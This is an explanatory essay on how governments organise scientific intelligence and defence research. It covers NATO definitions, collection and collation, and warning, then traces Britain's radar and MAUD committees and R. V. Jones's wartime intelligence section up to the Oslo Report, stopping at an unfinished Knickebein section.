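# How governments organise scientific intelligence and defence research for emerging technologies, from wartime Britain to AI

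## What scientific intelligence is and the choices in organising it

Scientific intelligence, also called scientific and technical intelligence, is the work of finding out what new weapons or technologies another state is developing, how they work and what they can do. It became a separate job in September 1939, when the British Air Ministry took the physicist R. V. Jones into its intelligence branch to study new German weapons. No intelligence service had employed a scientist before, according to *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, a mid-1970s paper by the CIA analyst Robert Clark. Jones wrote in *The Scientific Intelligencer* in 1956 that every major power by then treated the work as an important part of its defences.

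Britain and the United States have tried many ways of organising scientific intelligence, and in the 2020s they began to set up bodies with a related task for artificial intelligence (AI), such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. A difficulty common to all these arrangements is that the people who can obtain the information usually cannot interpret it, and those who can interpret it usually have no power to act on it.

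### What the term covers

NATO's intelligence doctrine defines scientific and technical intelligence as covering foreign research and development, both basic and applied, along with production techniques, new technology and the capabilities of weapons. NATO treats technical intelligence as the part of this field that deals with foreign equipment and how well it performs. Its practitioners take apart and test things such as a captured radar or a piece of software, often to help design countermeasures.

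Definitions of scientific intelligence differ mainly on how early in a technology's development monitoring should start. The American military's joint doctrine ties the term to science "with warfare potential" and above all to weapon systems, according to *An Inflection Point for Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (Holmes and Greenlee, 2018). The Scientific Intelligence Committee, which brought several American agencies together from 1949, defined it much more broadly to cover "scientific potential, activity, and intent", including the discovery of new principles. Houghton (2013), in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, traces the broader view to the atomic bomb, after which any estimate of the threat a country posed had to consider its scientists, laboratories and scientific education.

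Holmes and Greenlee prefer the wide definition because they expect a government with a narrow one to hire too few analysts. Holmes runs a school that trains such analysts and so has a stake in the answer. But their argument is good for emerging technologies, because a government that waits for a finished weapon to examine loses much of the time it had to prepare.

In defence research, unlike scientific intelligence, a state builds its own technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Science and Technology Funding* counts basic research, applied research and advanced technology development as the early stages that make up "defense science and technology" in the American budget. Defence research coordination means deciding which of this work goes ahead, who does it and with what money, and then getting the results to the forces that need them. A research programme succeeds if its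 equipment works, whereas an intelligence section has to describe somebody else's equipment accurately and in time to be useful.

Scientific intelligence and defence research still depend heavily on each other. Clark listed six sources for the scientific analyst: photographs, signals, human sources, foreign publications, the results of American research, and the laws of physics. An analyst can learn from American research what has already been done, and from the laws of physics what anyone could do, though few people think of either as an intelligence source. Some of Clark's colleagues complained that they could find out about Soviet research more easily than about American research. Defence research also depends on intelligence, since a new weapon often requires a countermeasure that only a laboratory can produce.

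General science advice is less closely related to scientific intelligence. An adviser who tells ministers about floods or vaccines may face poor data and disagreement among specialists, but a scientific intelligence analyst faces an opponent who conceals evidence and sometimes plants false evidence.

### From a report to a countermeasure

For example, a dockworker might tell a foreign intelligence officer that a rival navy has fitted a large winch to the stern of a frigate.

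The dockworker's conversation is an example of *collection*, the gathering of information from sources such as agents, intercepted signals, photographs, captured equipment and publications. The two people talking may not know what the winch is for, so errors can enter the report before anyone writes it down. NATO staffs therefore grade each report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. They judge the two separately because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A possible story from a dockworker with a fair record would be graded C3.

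*Collation* means combining the report with everything else on the same subject and working out what it all means. In NATO's usage, the word covers only grouping and recording, while evaluation, analysis, integration and interpretation are later steps. Jones used it for both grouping and judging the material. This wider sense is more useful for comparing organisations, because the question is usually which office did both. Later writers tend to call the judging part *assessment* or *analysis*.

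Suppose the collator finds a photograph of the same frigate, an order for several kilometres of cable, and a paper on underwater sound by an engineer at the rival's naval college. The photograph adds little, because it shows the same winch that the dockworker saw. The cable order and the paper are new, and they point to a string of underwater microphones that the ship will tow to listen for submarines. In an assessment, analysts would then estimate how far away the device can detect a submarine and when the rest of the fleet will have it, and state how sure they are.

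Intelligence must then reach the people who can act on it, such as the navy. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study for the American National Intelligence University, treats warning as explicit communication that aims to persuade a decision-maker and bring about a decision. A paragraph well inside a weekly summary would not qualify. Jones had made much the same demand in his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, where he said that being right was not enough if the operational or research staff did not take the correct measures.

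A *countermeasure* is an action that removes or reduces the advantage of an opponent's technology. The navy in the example could send its submarines by another route, drop decoys that imitate their noise, or build quieter boats. A new route takes a day to arrange, but a new class of submarine takes many years. The countermeasures available therefore depend on when the warning arrives, and even an accurate assessment can come too late for all but the weakest countermeasures.

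### In by source, out by subject

The dockworker's report reached headquarters through the people who run agents, the photograph through a photographic unit, and the cable order, perhaps, through an interception service. The admiral wants to know about submarine detection and has no interest in the channels. Jones described the general problem in the 1947 lecture. Information enters an intelligence organisation sorted by source and has to leave it sorted by subject, and "it is this changeover inside the machine that causes all the difficulty."

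However intelligence is organised, material collected by source has to be handed at some point to people who work by subject. Running agents, taking aerial photographs and breaking ciphers are separate crafts, each with its own staff and secrets to protect, so dividing collection by subject would mean building each craft several times. If all the work stayed divided by source, the admiral would get three reports that nobody had compared.

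In the orthodox British system of the Second World War, the intelligence branches of the army, navy and air force collated intelligence, while separate sections serving all three collected it. Jones thought this split left collators with too little contact with the sources to steer them, and left no one responsible for inventing new sources. That work lay outside the collators' terms of reference, and each collecting body dealt only with the kind of source it already had. In the invented case, the best evidence about the towed device might come from a microphone on the seabed, but neither a photographic unit nor an office that runs agents would propose one.

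Collectors also have several customers. The same codebreakers may serve a commander who wants tomorrow's ship movements and a scientific analyst who wants clues to a weapon two years away. Jones, speaking to a CIA audience in 1993 (*Some Lessons in Intelligence*), thought people were naturally drawn to the short-term work because they enjoy seeing quick results.

Jones's remedy was to put collection and collation into one small section, so that the same few people saw both the photograph and the intercept. It is uncertain how well this would work elsewhere. Jones warned the CIA audience that its operations were vastly larger than the wartime ones, and that on a large scale the ability to coordinate many people may matter more than individual skill. Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, also observes that the history of the subject has relied almost entirely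 on Jones's own memories. The source-to-subject problem follows from how collection works, but the claim that a small unified section solves it depends much more on Jones's own account of running one.

### Why new technologies are harder to judge

Analysts can infer a lot about an established kind of weapon from a few measurements. Clark reasoned that a rival's long-range missile is probably meant for missile silos if it lands within a quarter of a nautical mile of its target, and for cities and industrial sites if it can do no better than half a mile. Analysts can make that inference because missiles already exist and people have experience building them. A new technology has no such record. Its own developers may not yet know whether it will work, in which case spying on them could not settle the question.

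The task of scientific intelligence depends heavily on which side, if either, has built the weapon. Jones distinguished three situations in 1956, and Clark later added a fourth, in which neither side has it.

| | The rival has built it | The rival has not built it |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side has built it** | The ordinary case: home experts can explain the weapon and help to read the evidence | Analysts have to prove a negative |
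| **Own side has not built it** | The most dangerous case: home experts may refuse to believe the evidence | Nobody knows the physical limits, and speculation has little to check it |

Proving a negative is hard because an absence of reports may only mean that the collectors looked in the wrong places. As an Air Force intelligence officer in the early 1960s, Clark read year after year that the Soviet Union was "probably developing" a particular type of radar for its fighters. As far as Clark could tell, it still had not developed the radar by 1974, and the estimate was no easier to disprove than ten years before.

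Most emerging technologies belong in the bottom row, where home expertise is weakest. Specialists who have tried something and failed tend to conclude that it is physically impossible, and they then discourage everyone else from trying. A successful demonstration would settle the argument, but intelligence is supposed to give warning before a rival makes one. False alarms are also common. Clark found that when neither side had built a technology, the alarming proposals usually came from people outside the intelligence agencies, some of them influential. Analysts spent months on these ideas, which came back a few years later in a slightly different form.

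Both kinds of error are serious. A missed warning leaves no time for a countermeasure, while a false alarm takes scientists and money away from real dangers and makes the next warning easier to ignore. Weighing the cost of a countermeasure against the damage it would prevent is an unreliable guide to when to warn. If a countermeasure costs one unit and would prevent a hundred units of damage, the calculation favours preparing at any probability above one in a hundred. But nobody can supply a trustworthy probability for a device without precedents, and the calculation leaves out the credibility lost with each false alarm. Analysts have to remain credible while warning early enough for officials to act, and the CIA acknowledges in *Strategic Warning* that such judgements are inherently open to error.

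Writers on warning disagree about where to set the threshold for issuing one. Jones wanted analysts to wait until they could say what the danger was, so that the staff could take definite action. Proctor wants them to give possibilities more attention than probabilities. Considering the purpose of a warning narrows the disagreement. Proctor separates exploratory warning, which informs strategy and spending, from the kinds that lead to preventive action or move forces. The dockworker's winch would justify another reconnaissance flight but not a redesign of the submarine fleet.

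### Five questions for comparing organisations

Governments have answered these problems in very different ways, and five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Are collection and collation under one head? A single head can send a collector back for a missing detail and can decide to develop a new kind of source. The risk is that nobody independent checks the sources. Jones, who favoured the single head, conceded that officers can grow so close to their sources that they misjudge what the information is worth.

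2. Does one person or a committee decide? One person can decide quickly and has to answer for the result. In a large group, Jones warned, each member may assume in an emergency that someone else will act. Committees do bring in the departments that will have to carry out the decision, and they can stop a strong personality from running away with a weak case. Clark, no friend of expert opinion, credited an independent committee with breaking a deadlock between CIA and Air Force analysts over the size of a Soviet missile. Committees also differ in what they do with dissent. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings departments and agencies together to agree assessments, issues a single text, whereas American estimates can record who disagreed.

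3. How many steps separate the analyst from the decision-maker? Every step is a chance to lose a caveat. War on the Rocks' *More Art than Science* cites a report that squeezed a highly technical assessment of Iraq's suspected weapons programmes into a few sentences while trying to keep the sourcing and the levels of confidence. A short chain helps, especially when the decision-maker has no scientific training. It also exposes the analyst to the temptation to find what the decision-maker hopes to hear.

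4. What authority do outside experts have? They can serve as one source among several, or they can have the last word. Jones compared the expert to a spy on the laws of nature, whose evidence deserves great weight and the same questioning as any other spy's. On that view the final judgement belongs to scientists who specialise in intelligence. Jones admitted that the experts had sometimes been right when every other source was wrong, so the rule guarantees nothing. Paid outsiders raise a further worry. Clark recalled a contractor whose first question, on arriving for instructions, was what the agency wanted the company to prove.

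5. Does the body outlast the emergency that created it? War supplies prisoners, captured documents and wrecked equipment, and it soon shows whether an assessment was right. Peace takes most of that away just as budgets fall. A body that closes loses its files and the memories of its staff, along with a reputation for accuracy that may have taken years to earn. Decline can be slower than closure: colleagues told Holmes and Greenlee that the number of American scientific intelligence specialists had dwindled since the Cold War while the list of subjects kept growing. Permanence has a price too. Intelligence organisations escape most public scrutiny, and Jones admitted that some of them use secrecy to hide inefficiency.

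## British research committees for radar and the atomic bomb, 1934 to 1941

Between 1934 and 1941 two committees of British scientists each persuaded the government to back an unproven idea. The Tizard Committee, named after its chairman, the chemist and former test pilot Henry Tizard, promoted radar and helped to build the air defence system that used it. The MAUD Committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Both did defence research rather than intelligence. Neither could order anything to be built, so much of their work was persuading those with the authority to do so.

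### The search for a defence against bombers

In the early 1930s many people in British politics thought there was no defence against bombing. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and air exercises in 1934 seemed to prove him right. Well over half the bombers reached their targets unopposed, even though the defenders knew the routes and targets in advance, according to Purbeck Radar. The army was testing huge concrete mirrors that gave early warning by focusing engine noise on a microphone. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* puts the warning at about four minutes for an aircraft flying at 500 kilometres an hour. The aircraft would have moved some 15 kilometres while its sound travelled to the mirror.

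In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, a scientific civil servant at the Air Ministry, collected the ministry's files on air defence and found only fifty-three. In *Gentlemanly professionals within the Civil Service*, Chaston (1997) used Tizard's papers and the government archives to reconstruct what followed. Rowe warned Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless scientists found a new aid to air defence. Wimperis discussed the problem over lunch with the physiologist A. V. Hill, who had run research on anti-aircraft gunnery in the First World War. In November Wimperis proposed a committee of outside scientists because the ministry had too few researchers to survey the subject itself.

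The result was the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence. Its chairman was Tizard, who ran Imperial College and already chaired the Aeronautical Research Committee. The other members were Hill, Wimperis and Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, and Rowe was secretary. The ministry asked them to consider how new scientific knowledge could "strengthen the present methods of defence against hostile aircraft" and let them consult any expert they liked. The outside members served without pay. The committee had no laboratory or research budget, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) did not have to take its advice.

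### From a death ray to radar

British radar research began in January 1935, when Wimperis asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, how much power a "death ray" would need to kill a pilot or disable an aircraft. Watson-Watt and his deputy, Arnold Wilkins, found the idea hopeless.

Watson-Watt and Wilkins later disagreed about whose idea it was to detect aircraft by radio. Watson-Watt said it came to him while he was drafting the reply. Wilkins remembered Watson-Watt asking what else might help the Air Ministry, and said that he himself had then recalled a report by Post Office engineers of aircraft causing echoes on their equipment. The two men calculated how much power it would take to detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected, and found that the amount was achievable.

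Watson-Watt's second memorandum, which reached the ministry on 12 February, described how to measure distance as well. A transmitter sends a very short pulse, and a receiver times the echo. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an echo that takes that long to return comes from an aircraft 150 kilometres away. Watson-Watt's staff already used the same technique to study the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere. Much of the method and equipment therefore existed before anyone thought of using them for air defence.

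Wimperis asked for £10,000 to begin experiments. Hugh Dowding, the RAF officer in charge of research and development, wanted a demonstration first. On 26 February Watson-Watt, Wilkins and Rowe set up a receiver in a field near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and a Heyford bomber flew past several times. A spot on the receiver's screen, normally an eighth of an inch long, stretched to as much as an inch and a quarter as the aircraft approached and shrank as it left. The equipment picked up the bomber up to eight miles away, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*.

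The experiment was fairly weak. The BBC station transmitted continuously, so the test showed that an aircraft reflected detectable radio waves but not that a pulse could measure its distance. Watson-Watt had the bomber trail a long aerial to improve the odds, and told Dowding beforehand that a failure would prove nothing. Chaston thinks that Tizard and Wimperis took a good deal on trust, partly because their committee badly needed a success. But the visible echo was hard to explain away, and it only had to justify further experiments. Wimperis noted in his diary that he could now have "all the money I want within reason". The government went on to authorise the first five stations of a coastal chain, and a research station at Bawdsey in Suffolk was operating by August 1936, as Purbeck Radar records.

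### The rival subcommittee

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and friend of Winston Churchill, had been campaigning for a different kind of committee since the summer of 1934. He wanted it under the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated defence policy across departments, because he expected the Air Ministry to be slow and defensive. According to the Churchill Archives Centre's summary of a letter he sent Churchill in January 1935, Lindemann called Tizard a good man but objected that he and Wimperis both took salaries from the Air Ministry. He added that the other two members had never had anything to do with aeroplanes. He argued that Britain needed a committee with instructions to find new methods and the power to carry out the experiments.

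The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, agreed to this plan that month, apparently without knowing that the Air Ministry had already appointed Tizard. Baldwin ended the confusion by keeping both bodies. A new Air Defence Research Sub-Committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence met from April 1935 under Philip Cunliffe-Lister, who soon became air minister and Lord Swinton. The sub-committee dealt with policy, and Tizard's group continued as the technical committee.

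The arrangement helped Tizard, who sat on the new body and could put his case to ministers directly, but it also gave ministers another chance to reject the scientists' recommendations. Churchill joined the subcommittee in July on condition that Lindemann joined Tizard's committee. Tizard and Lindemann had been friends since their student days in Berlin, but they spent the next year quarrelling.

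### The quarrel between Tizard and Lindemann

Lindemann's two favourite projects were detecting aircraft by the infrared radiation from their engines and scattering "aerial mines", explosives hung on wires from parachutes, in the path of bombers. The committee funded both. From January 1936 its infrared funding paid R. V. Jones, a young physicist in Lindemann's laboratory (Hayward, 2000, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Reginald Victor Jones CH FRS*). The argument was about how much priority the two projects should have.

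Lindemann also thought that a committee was the wrong way to run experiments. Success might take fifty or a hundred experiments, each depending on the one before, and a committee that met about once a month would delay every step. He wanted to give each project to someone who believed in it and to consult the committee only occasionally. Radar was his best example, because Watson-Watt had suggested the method and was free to do the experiments he thought necessary. This is a good argument about how to run a project once it has been chosen, but it helps much less in choosing between projects, since every project has someone who believes in it, as Lindemann did in aerial mines.

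Tizard argued that scarce people and money should go to the most promising work first, and that members should settle technical disagreements inside the committee. Lindemann instead took them to Churchill, who raised them on the subcommittee to which Tizard reported. In June 1936 Churchill circulated a paper attacking the committee for neglecting aerial mines. Tizard wrote in a reply to Lindemann, published as *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, that "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress." After a furious meeting on 15 July, Hill and Blackett resigned. Swinton dissolved the committee, then re-formed it without Lindemann and added the radio physicist Edward Appleton.

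The novelist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in *Science and Government* (1961). In Snow's version, which Chicago Boyz retells, Lindemann spent twelve months abusing Tizard over the priority given to radar while Tizard patiently pressed on with it. Tizard is simply right in this account. Historians and participants have since corrected it in several ways.

Lindemann's view of radar changed. The committee's minutes for October 1935 record him disparaging it because an enemy could jam it. But by February 1936, according to Glueckstein (2022), he was praising Watson-Watt's progress to Churchill. Jones wrote in 1961 that Lindemann's minority report of July 1936 made the reverse of the complaint Snow described. Jones had been Lindemann's student, so he was not a neutral witness, though he had also worked for Tizard. Cummings, in *People, ideas, machines VII*, summarises Jones's later judgement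 that both sides were partly right, and that Lindemann had the better physical intuition and Tizard more common sense. Lindemann had rightly stressed, for instance, that radar would need a communication system to carry its information to the fighters.

Other witnesses were less forgiving of Lindemann. Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* reports that Sholto Douglas, an RAF officer who worked closely with Tizard, thought Lindemann never really believed in radar.

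Snow also left out how far Tizard's own side shared Lindemann's impatience. In March 1936 the committee recommended that the Air Ministry hire Watson-Watt to run Bawdsey, but negotiations with the Treasury delayed the appointment for fifteen weeks. Swinton struck out a recommendation for frequent exercises in which scientists could study interception. By late June Rowe was suggesting to Tizard that Churchill could make "a real scandal" of the lack of exercises, and Hill was prepared to take his reasons for resigning to the Labour Party or the *Daily Mail*.

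Tizard also engaged in politics. Chaston shows him cultivating Swinton and the cabinet secretary, Maurice Hankey, as carefully as Lindemann cultivated Churchill. Tizard needed Swinton and Hankey to approve his programme, while Churchill was its loudest critic.

Tizard was right about the main technical choice, because radar worked and the aerial mines made no comparable progress. Lindemann was right that the ministry was slow, but the way he said so made it harder for anyone else to press the complaint, since scientists who agreed about the delays did not want to be seen siding with him. Churchill was still angry two years later. In a letter of June 1938, published as *Churchill’s frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee*, he compared the subcommittee's work to a "slow-motion picture" and predicted that nothing effective would come of it for two years. The work on radar was already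 well advanced when he wrote, which allowed radar stations to give warning of German raids in the summer of 1940.

### Biggin Hill and the start of operational research

A radar station on the coast could detect an approaching raid, but somebody still had to tell fighter pilots which way to fly and correct their course whenever the bombers turned. On 13 July 1936, two days before the meeting that broke up his committee, Tizard got approval for trials from Christopher Courtney, the deputy chief of the air staff. The trials were to find out how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if controllers learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast.

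The trials began that August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. The radar chain didn't exist yet, so the RAF ran them without radar to work out how to use the information the chain would supply. At first the bombers flew straight from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers were allowed to turn freely, controllers had to keep recalculating, and some interceptions failed.

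The controllers improved with practice, and by April 1937 they had brought fighters to within three miles of the bomber in 85 per cent of twenty experiments, even when the bomber changed height, speed and course. That might be close enough on a clear day but not at night, and the airborne radar that night fighters needed did not come into effective use until 1941.

Campbell, whose account appeared in an RAF journal, is Douglas's daughter and wants to give him more of the credit that usually goes to Dowding. Her evidence supports dividing that credit among several people. Courtney approved the trials, Douglas found the aircraft, and the officers at Biggin Hill worked out the methods with little interference from their superiors. Dowding, who took over Fighter Command in July 1936, asked for more staff and time for the trials but complained more than once that the Air Ministry was bypassing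 him.

Fighter Command still had to combine reports from many stations, which might disagree about the same aircraft. A "filter room", first developed at Bawdsey, began work at Dowding's headquarters in November 1938. It collated the stations' reports within minutes into a single set of tracks, organised by raid.

Operational research, the scientific study of how equipment and tactics perform in use, grew out of this work. Tizard explained the need for it in March 1936, when he wrote that the remaining problems of air defence were tactical and that scientific help was useful "and perhaps essential", but so was experience of flying and command. At Biggin Hill, scientists and officers changed one condition at a time and counted the interceptions. The name came into use at Bawdsey in about 1938, after Rowe took charge there and assigned some of the staff to study how the radar chain worked in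 exercises. During the war, Blackett applied the approach to anti-aircraft guns and then to the campaign against U-boats.

Tizard tried the same approach with bombing, through a second committee for the scientific survey of air offence, which started in 1936 and achieved little. Jones's explanation, as Cummings reports it, was that the officers responsible for air defence were worried and listened to the scientists, while the bomber crews were sure they could already find their targets. Jones was unpopular for asking why, if that was true, so many bombers flew into hills on practice flights in Britain. The two committees had the same chairman and much the same powers, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that Tizard's method depended on the people he was advising thinking they had a problem.

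### The MAUD Committee and the critical mass

The second possibility came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Nazi Germany working at the University of Birmingham. Physicists had known since early 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split further nuclei. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this chain reaction to continue. The *critical mass* is the smallest amount that can sustain it. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the lighter kind that splits readily, and the leading physicist Niels Bohr had argued that this made a bomb unrealistic.

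In February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with pure uranium-235 instead of the natural mixture. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, which was about a hundred times too small. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) dramatises the episode. Nobody had yet measured the relevant properties of uranium-235 well. The critical radius depends on how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and mass grows with the cube of the radius, so halving that distance by mistake makes the calculated mass eight times too small. Despite the error, they were right that a bomb needed kilograms of material rather than tonnes, and that an aircraft could therefore carry it.

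Frisch and Peierls gave their memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, and Oliphant passed it to Tizard. A committee under the physicist George Thomson first met on 10 April 1940, according to Ptak (2008), with Oliphant, Blackett, James Chadwick, John Cockcroft and Philip Moon as members. Thomson took its code name, MAUD, from a puzzling reference to "Maud Ray" in a message from Bohr. It took the members three years to learn that she was a governess who had taught Bohr's son English, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* explains.

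The committee divided the problem among university laboratories. Chadwick's group at Liverpool measured how neutrons behave in uranium, which was needed to calculate the critical mass. Oxford looked for a way to separate uranium-235 on an industrial scale. Birmingham worked on theory and chemistry, and Cambridge studied slower chain reactions that might produce power. Most of the uncertainty could be removed cheaply at this stage, and a committee of professors with their own laboratories was well placed to do it.

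### What the MAUD report estimated

The Ministry of Aircraft Production issued the MAUD Committee's *Use of Uranium for a Bomb*, most of which Chadwick had written, in July 1941. The members said they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had changed their minds as the work went on.

The MAUD Committee (1941) recommended separating the uranium isotopes by turning uranium into a gas and passing it through many stages of very fine gauze, which the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. A kind of double gun would set off the bomb by firing together two pieces of uranium, each smaller than the critical mass. The committee took its time estimate from Imperial Chemical Industries, the company most likely to do the work, and based its estimate of the probable damage on the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia.

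| | MAUD estimate, July 1941 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical mass of uranium-235 | 9 kg most likely, 43 kg on pessimistic assumptions | About 60 kg in the Los Alamos estimate of March 1943 |
| Material in one bomb | About 11 kg (25 lb) | About 64 kg of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons of TNT |
| Cost | About £5 million for a separation plant, then roughly $20 million | Nearly $2 billion for the whole Manhattan Project |
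| First bomb | Material ready by the end of 1943 | August 1945 |

The physics in the report was largely sound. The Hiroshima bomb used the gun method, and its yield per kilogram of uranium was about one and a half times what the committee had expected. The true critical mass was above even the committee's pessimistic figure, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), but a bomber could still carry the weapon. The committee was right that an error large enough to upset its general conclusions was most unlikely.

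The committee underestimated the cost and was badly wrong about the scale of the industry required. The comparison in the table is unfair to the British, however, because the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme, covered several methods of separation and a second type of bomb. American planners were also too optimistic. A wartime document in the National Security Archive puts the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million and the start of bomb production around the end of 1944. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, the head of the project expected the first gun-type bomb about 1 August 1945.

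These errors were relevant to different decisions. The price affected whether Britain could build a bomb during the war, but not whether a bomb was possible. An estimate of £5 million made a British plant look affordable. Part of the difficulty, as the committee admitted, was that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a quantity below the critical mass does not explode. The radar scientists had been able to test theirs in a morning with a borrowed bomber and BBC transmitter, but the MAUD scientists had to ask for a factory on the basis of calculations and laboratory measurements.

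The committee could recommend "the highest priority" for the work but could not grant it. Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell and Prime Minister Churchill's scientific adviser, put the case to him in late August. Churchill approved, and the government set up a secret programme called Tube Alloys, led by Wallace Akers of Imperial Chemical Industries. The process had taken about six weeks. Lindemann's private access to Churchill, which had made him impossible as a member of Tizard's committee, was now the quickest way to get a scientific recommendation accepted.

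### Sharing research with the United States

In September 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, Tizard led a small group of scientists and engineers there to share Britain's military research. They brought blueprints and prototypes. Evanson's *The Tizard Mission* describes how they offered British inventions in the hope of getting help with the war effort. Britain did not have enough factories to produce all its promising inventions, but the United States did.

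The most valuable item was the cavity magnetron, which John Randall and Henry Boot had developed at Birmingham earlier that year. It generated kilowatts of power at microwave frequencies, according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019). Shorter waves allow a small aerial to form a narrow beam, so the magnetron made accurate radar practical in aircraft. Tizard could hand over a working device and let American engineers measure its output themselves, which was much more persuasive than a written claim would have been.

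The British had only a written claim that an atomic bomb was feasible. In June 1941 the American research committee voted $241,000 for uranium work, less than half of what its uranium section had proposed. *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts that Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, already knew by then that the British were close to concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a draft of the MAUD report reached Bush and his colleague James Conant in July through their liaison office in London. The draft contained a specific design with a quantity of material and a date, which their own advisers had not given them.

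The MAUD Committee had no authority in Washington, and Bush had its figures checked. He described the report to President Roosevelt, who authorised him to find out whether a bomb could be made and at what cost. Bush asked the physicist Arthur Compton to lead a fresh review of the critical mass and the likely destruction, partly as a check on the British, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Bush and Conant did not show Compton's group the MAUD report, so the group had to reach its own answer. In November it estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a range wide enough to include both the British estimate and the correct figure.

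## R. V. Jones's scientific intelligence section, 1939 to 1945

In early 1939 the Tizard Committee knew almost nothing about German radar, although it knew a great deal about British radar. It asked the intelligence services whether Germany was developing radar, and they could not say. The Air Ministry responded by appointing R. V. Jones, who had no other scientist working with him until November 1940. His small section became the Assistant Directorate of Intelligence (Science), or ADI (Science), in 1941. The section worked out how German bombers found British cities at night, and later how German radar directed fighters against British bombers.

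### How the post arose

The Air Ministry ended Jones's infrared research in January 1938 and then sent him to the Admiralty Research Laboratory at Teddington. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers, *JONES, Reginald Victor*, says he thought of the move as exile. In May 1939 the Tizard Committee's secretary, A. E. Woodward-Nutt, visited him there and offered him a job working temporarily with the intelligence services to find out why they produced so little about German science and recommend improvements. Jones (1978) says in his memoir, *Most Secret War*, that he accepted at once.

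In his memoir, Jones gives 1 September 1939 as the agreed starting date, which allowed the laboratory time to replace him. In his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, he said he started on 11 September and blamed the delay on the Treasury, which had opposed the whole proposal. Either date left him no time to prepare before the war began.

Jones belonged to the Air Ministry's intelligence staff, but the ministry attached him to the air section of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), which ran Britain's agents abroad. He worked at the SIS headquarters, 54 Broadway (The Spectator, 1978). The location was useful because it put him close to the agents' reports.

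Jones's first task came from a mistranslated speech. On 19 September Hitler seemed to threaten Britain with a secret weapon, but he had been talking about the Luftwaffe, the German air force, as a whole. Jones went to Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, to search the old SIS files for clues. The files were vague, but he reported that gliding bombs, pilotless aircraft, long-range guns and rockets should all be taken seriously. He also met the codebreakers, whose help he would soon need.

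### The Oslo Report

That same autumn, an anonymous letter reached the British naval attaché in Oslo. The writer offered a report on German technical developments if the BBC opened its German news on a certain evening with "Hullo, hier ist London". The BBC did so, and the report arrived in early November.

The Oslo Report ran to about seven typed pages. Its author described two kinds of German radar, large rockets, rocket-driven glider bombs, an experimental station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, and a method of measuring an aircraft's distance from a radio station. According to *The Oslo Report 1939*, a member of the British embassy's staff translated it. The translator probably had to find English words for devices that nobody at the embassy had seen.

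Many officials thought the Germans had planted the report, because they believed no one man could have known about so many projects. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the source was unknown and had no track record. Jones kept the report and compared it with later evidence, and most of it turned out to be correct. The German physicist Hans Ferdinand Mayer had written it. Jones eventually met Mayer, but did not reveal his name until Mayer had died and his family had agreed.

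### The rejected plan of December 1939

Jones gave two accounts of his first proposal for organising scientific intelligence. In 1947 he said he had asked for one organisation to serve the whole defence system, because many weapons concerned at least two of the services, a single body would need fewer scientists than three separate ones, and he believed the work needed one head. In a paper in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997), he remembered proposing a section in each of the three services and another in SIS. Both accounts could be true if the sections were meant to work as one organisation, but the later version sounds much closer to the divided system he criticised.

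Tizard supported the plan, and the services had almost agreed to it when the Admiralty's deputy director of scientific research objected so strongly that the others gave way. The Admiralty then refused to let Jones have even one assistant, on the grounds that there was "not enough work to justify the employment of two people." Tom Bower later found the minute in the public records. In February 1940 the Air Ministry's own director of scientific research considered taking Jones back, but Jones persuaded him not to.

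Jones got help only after his first success, in June 1940. Flying Officer Harold Blyth, who worked for the head of the SIS air section, unofficially made himself Jones's assistant. By November Jones was working out the Luftwaffe's targets for the coming night, and he pointed out that nobody else could do this if a bomb hit him. The ministry then let him recruit the physicist Charles Frank. Jones said in 1947 that there were "never very many of us".

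The section was small even by its own ministry's standards. Sebastian Cox, a historian of the RAF, writes in the same Royal Air Force Historical Society volume that air intelligence grew from just under 40 officers in 1939 to more than 700 by the end of the war. By then 37 of them dealt only with airfields. At first most of the branch worked by country, which made little sense once Germany controlled airfields across Europe. Between November 1940 and the summer of 1941 the ministry reorganised the branch by subject and made Jones's section an assistant directorate.

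### Knickebein: from a scrap of paper to a jammer

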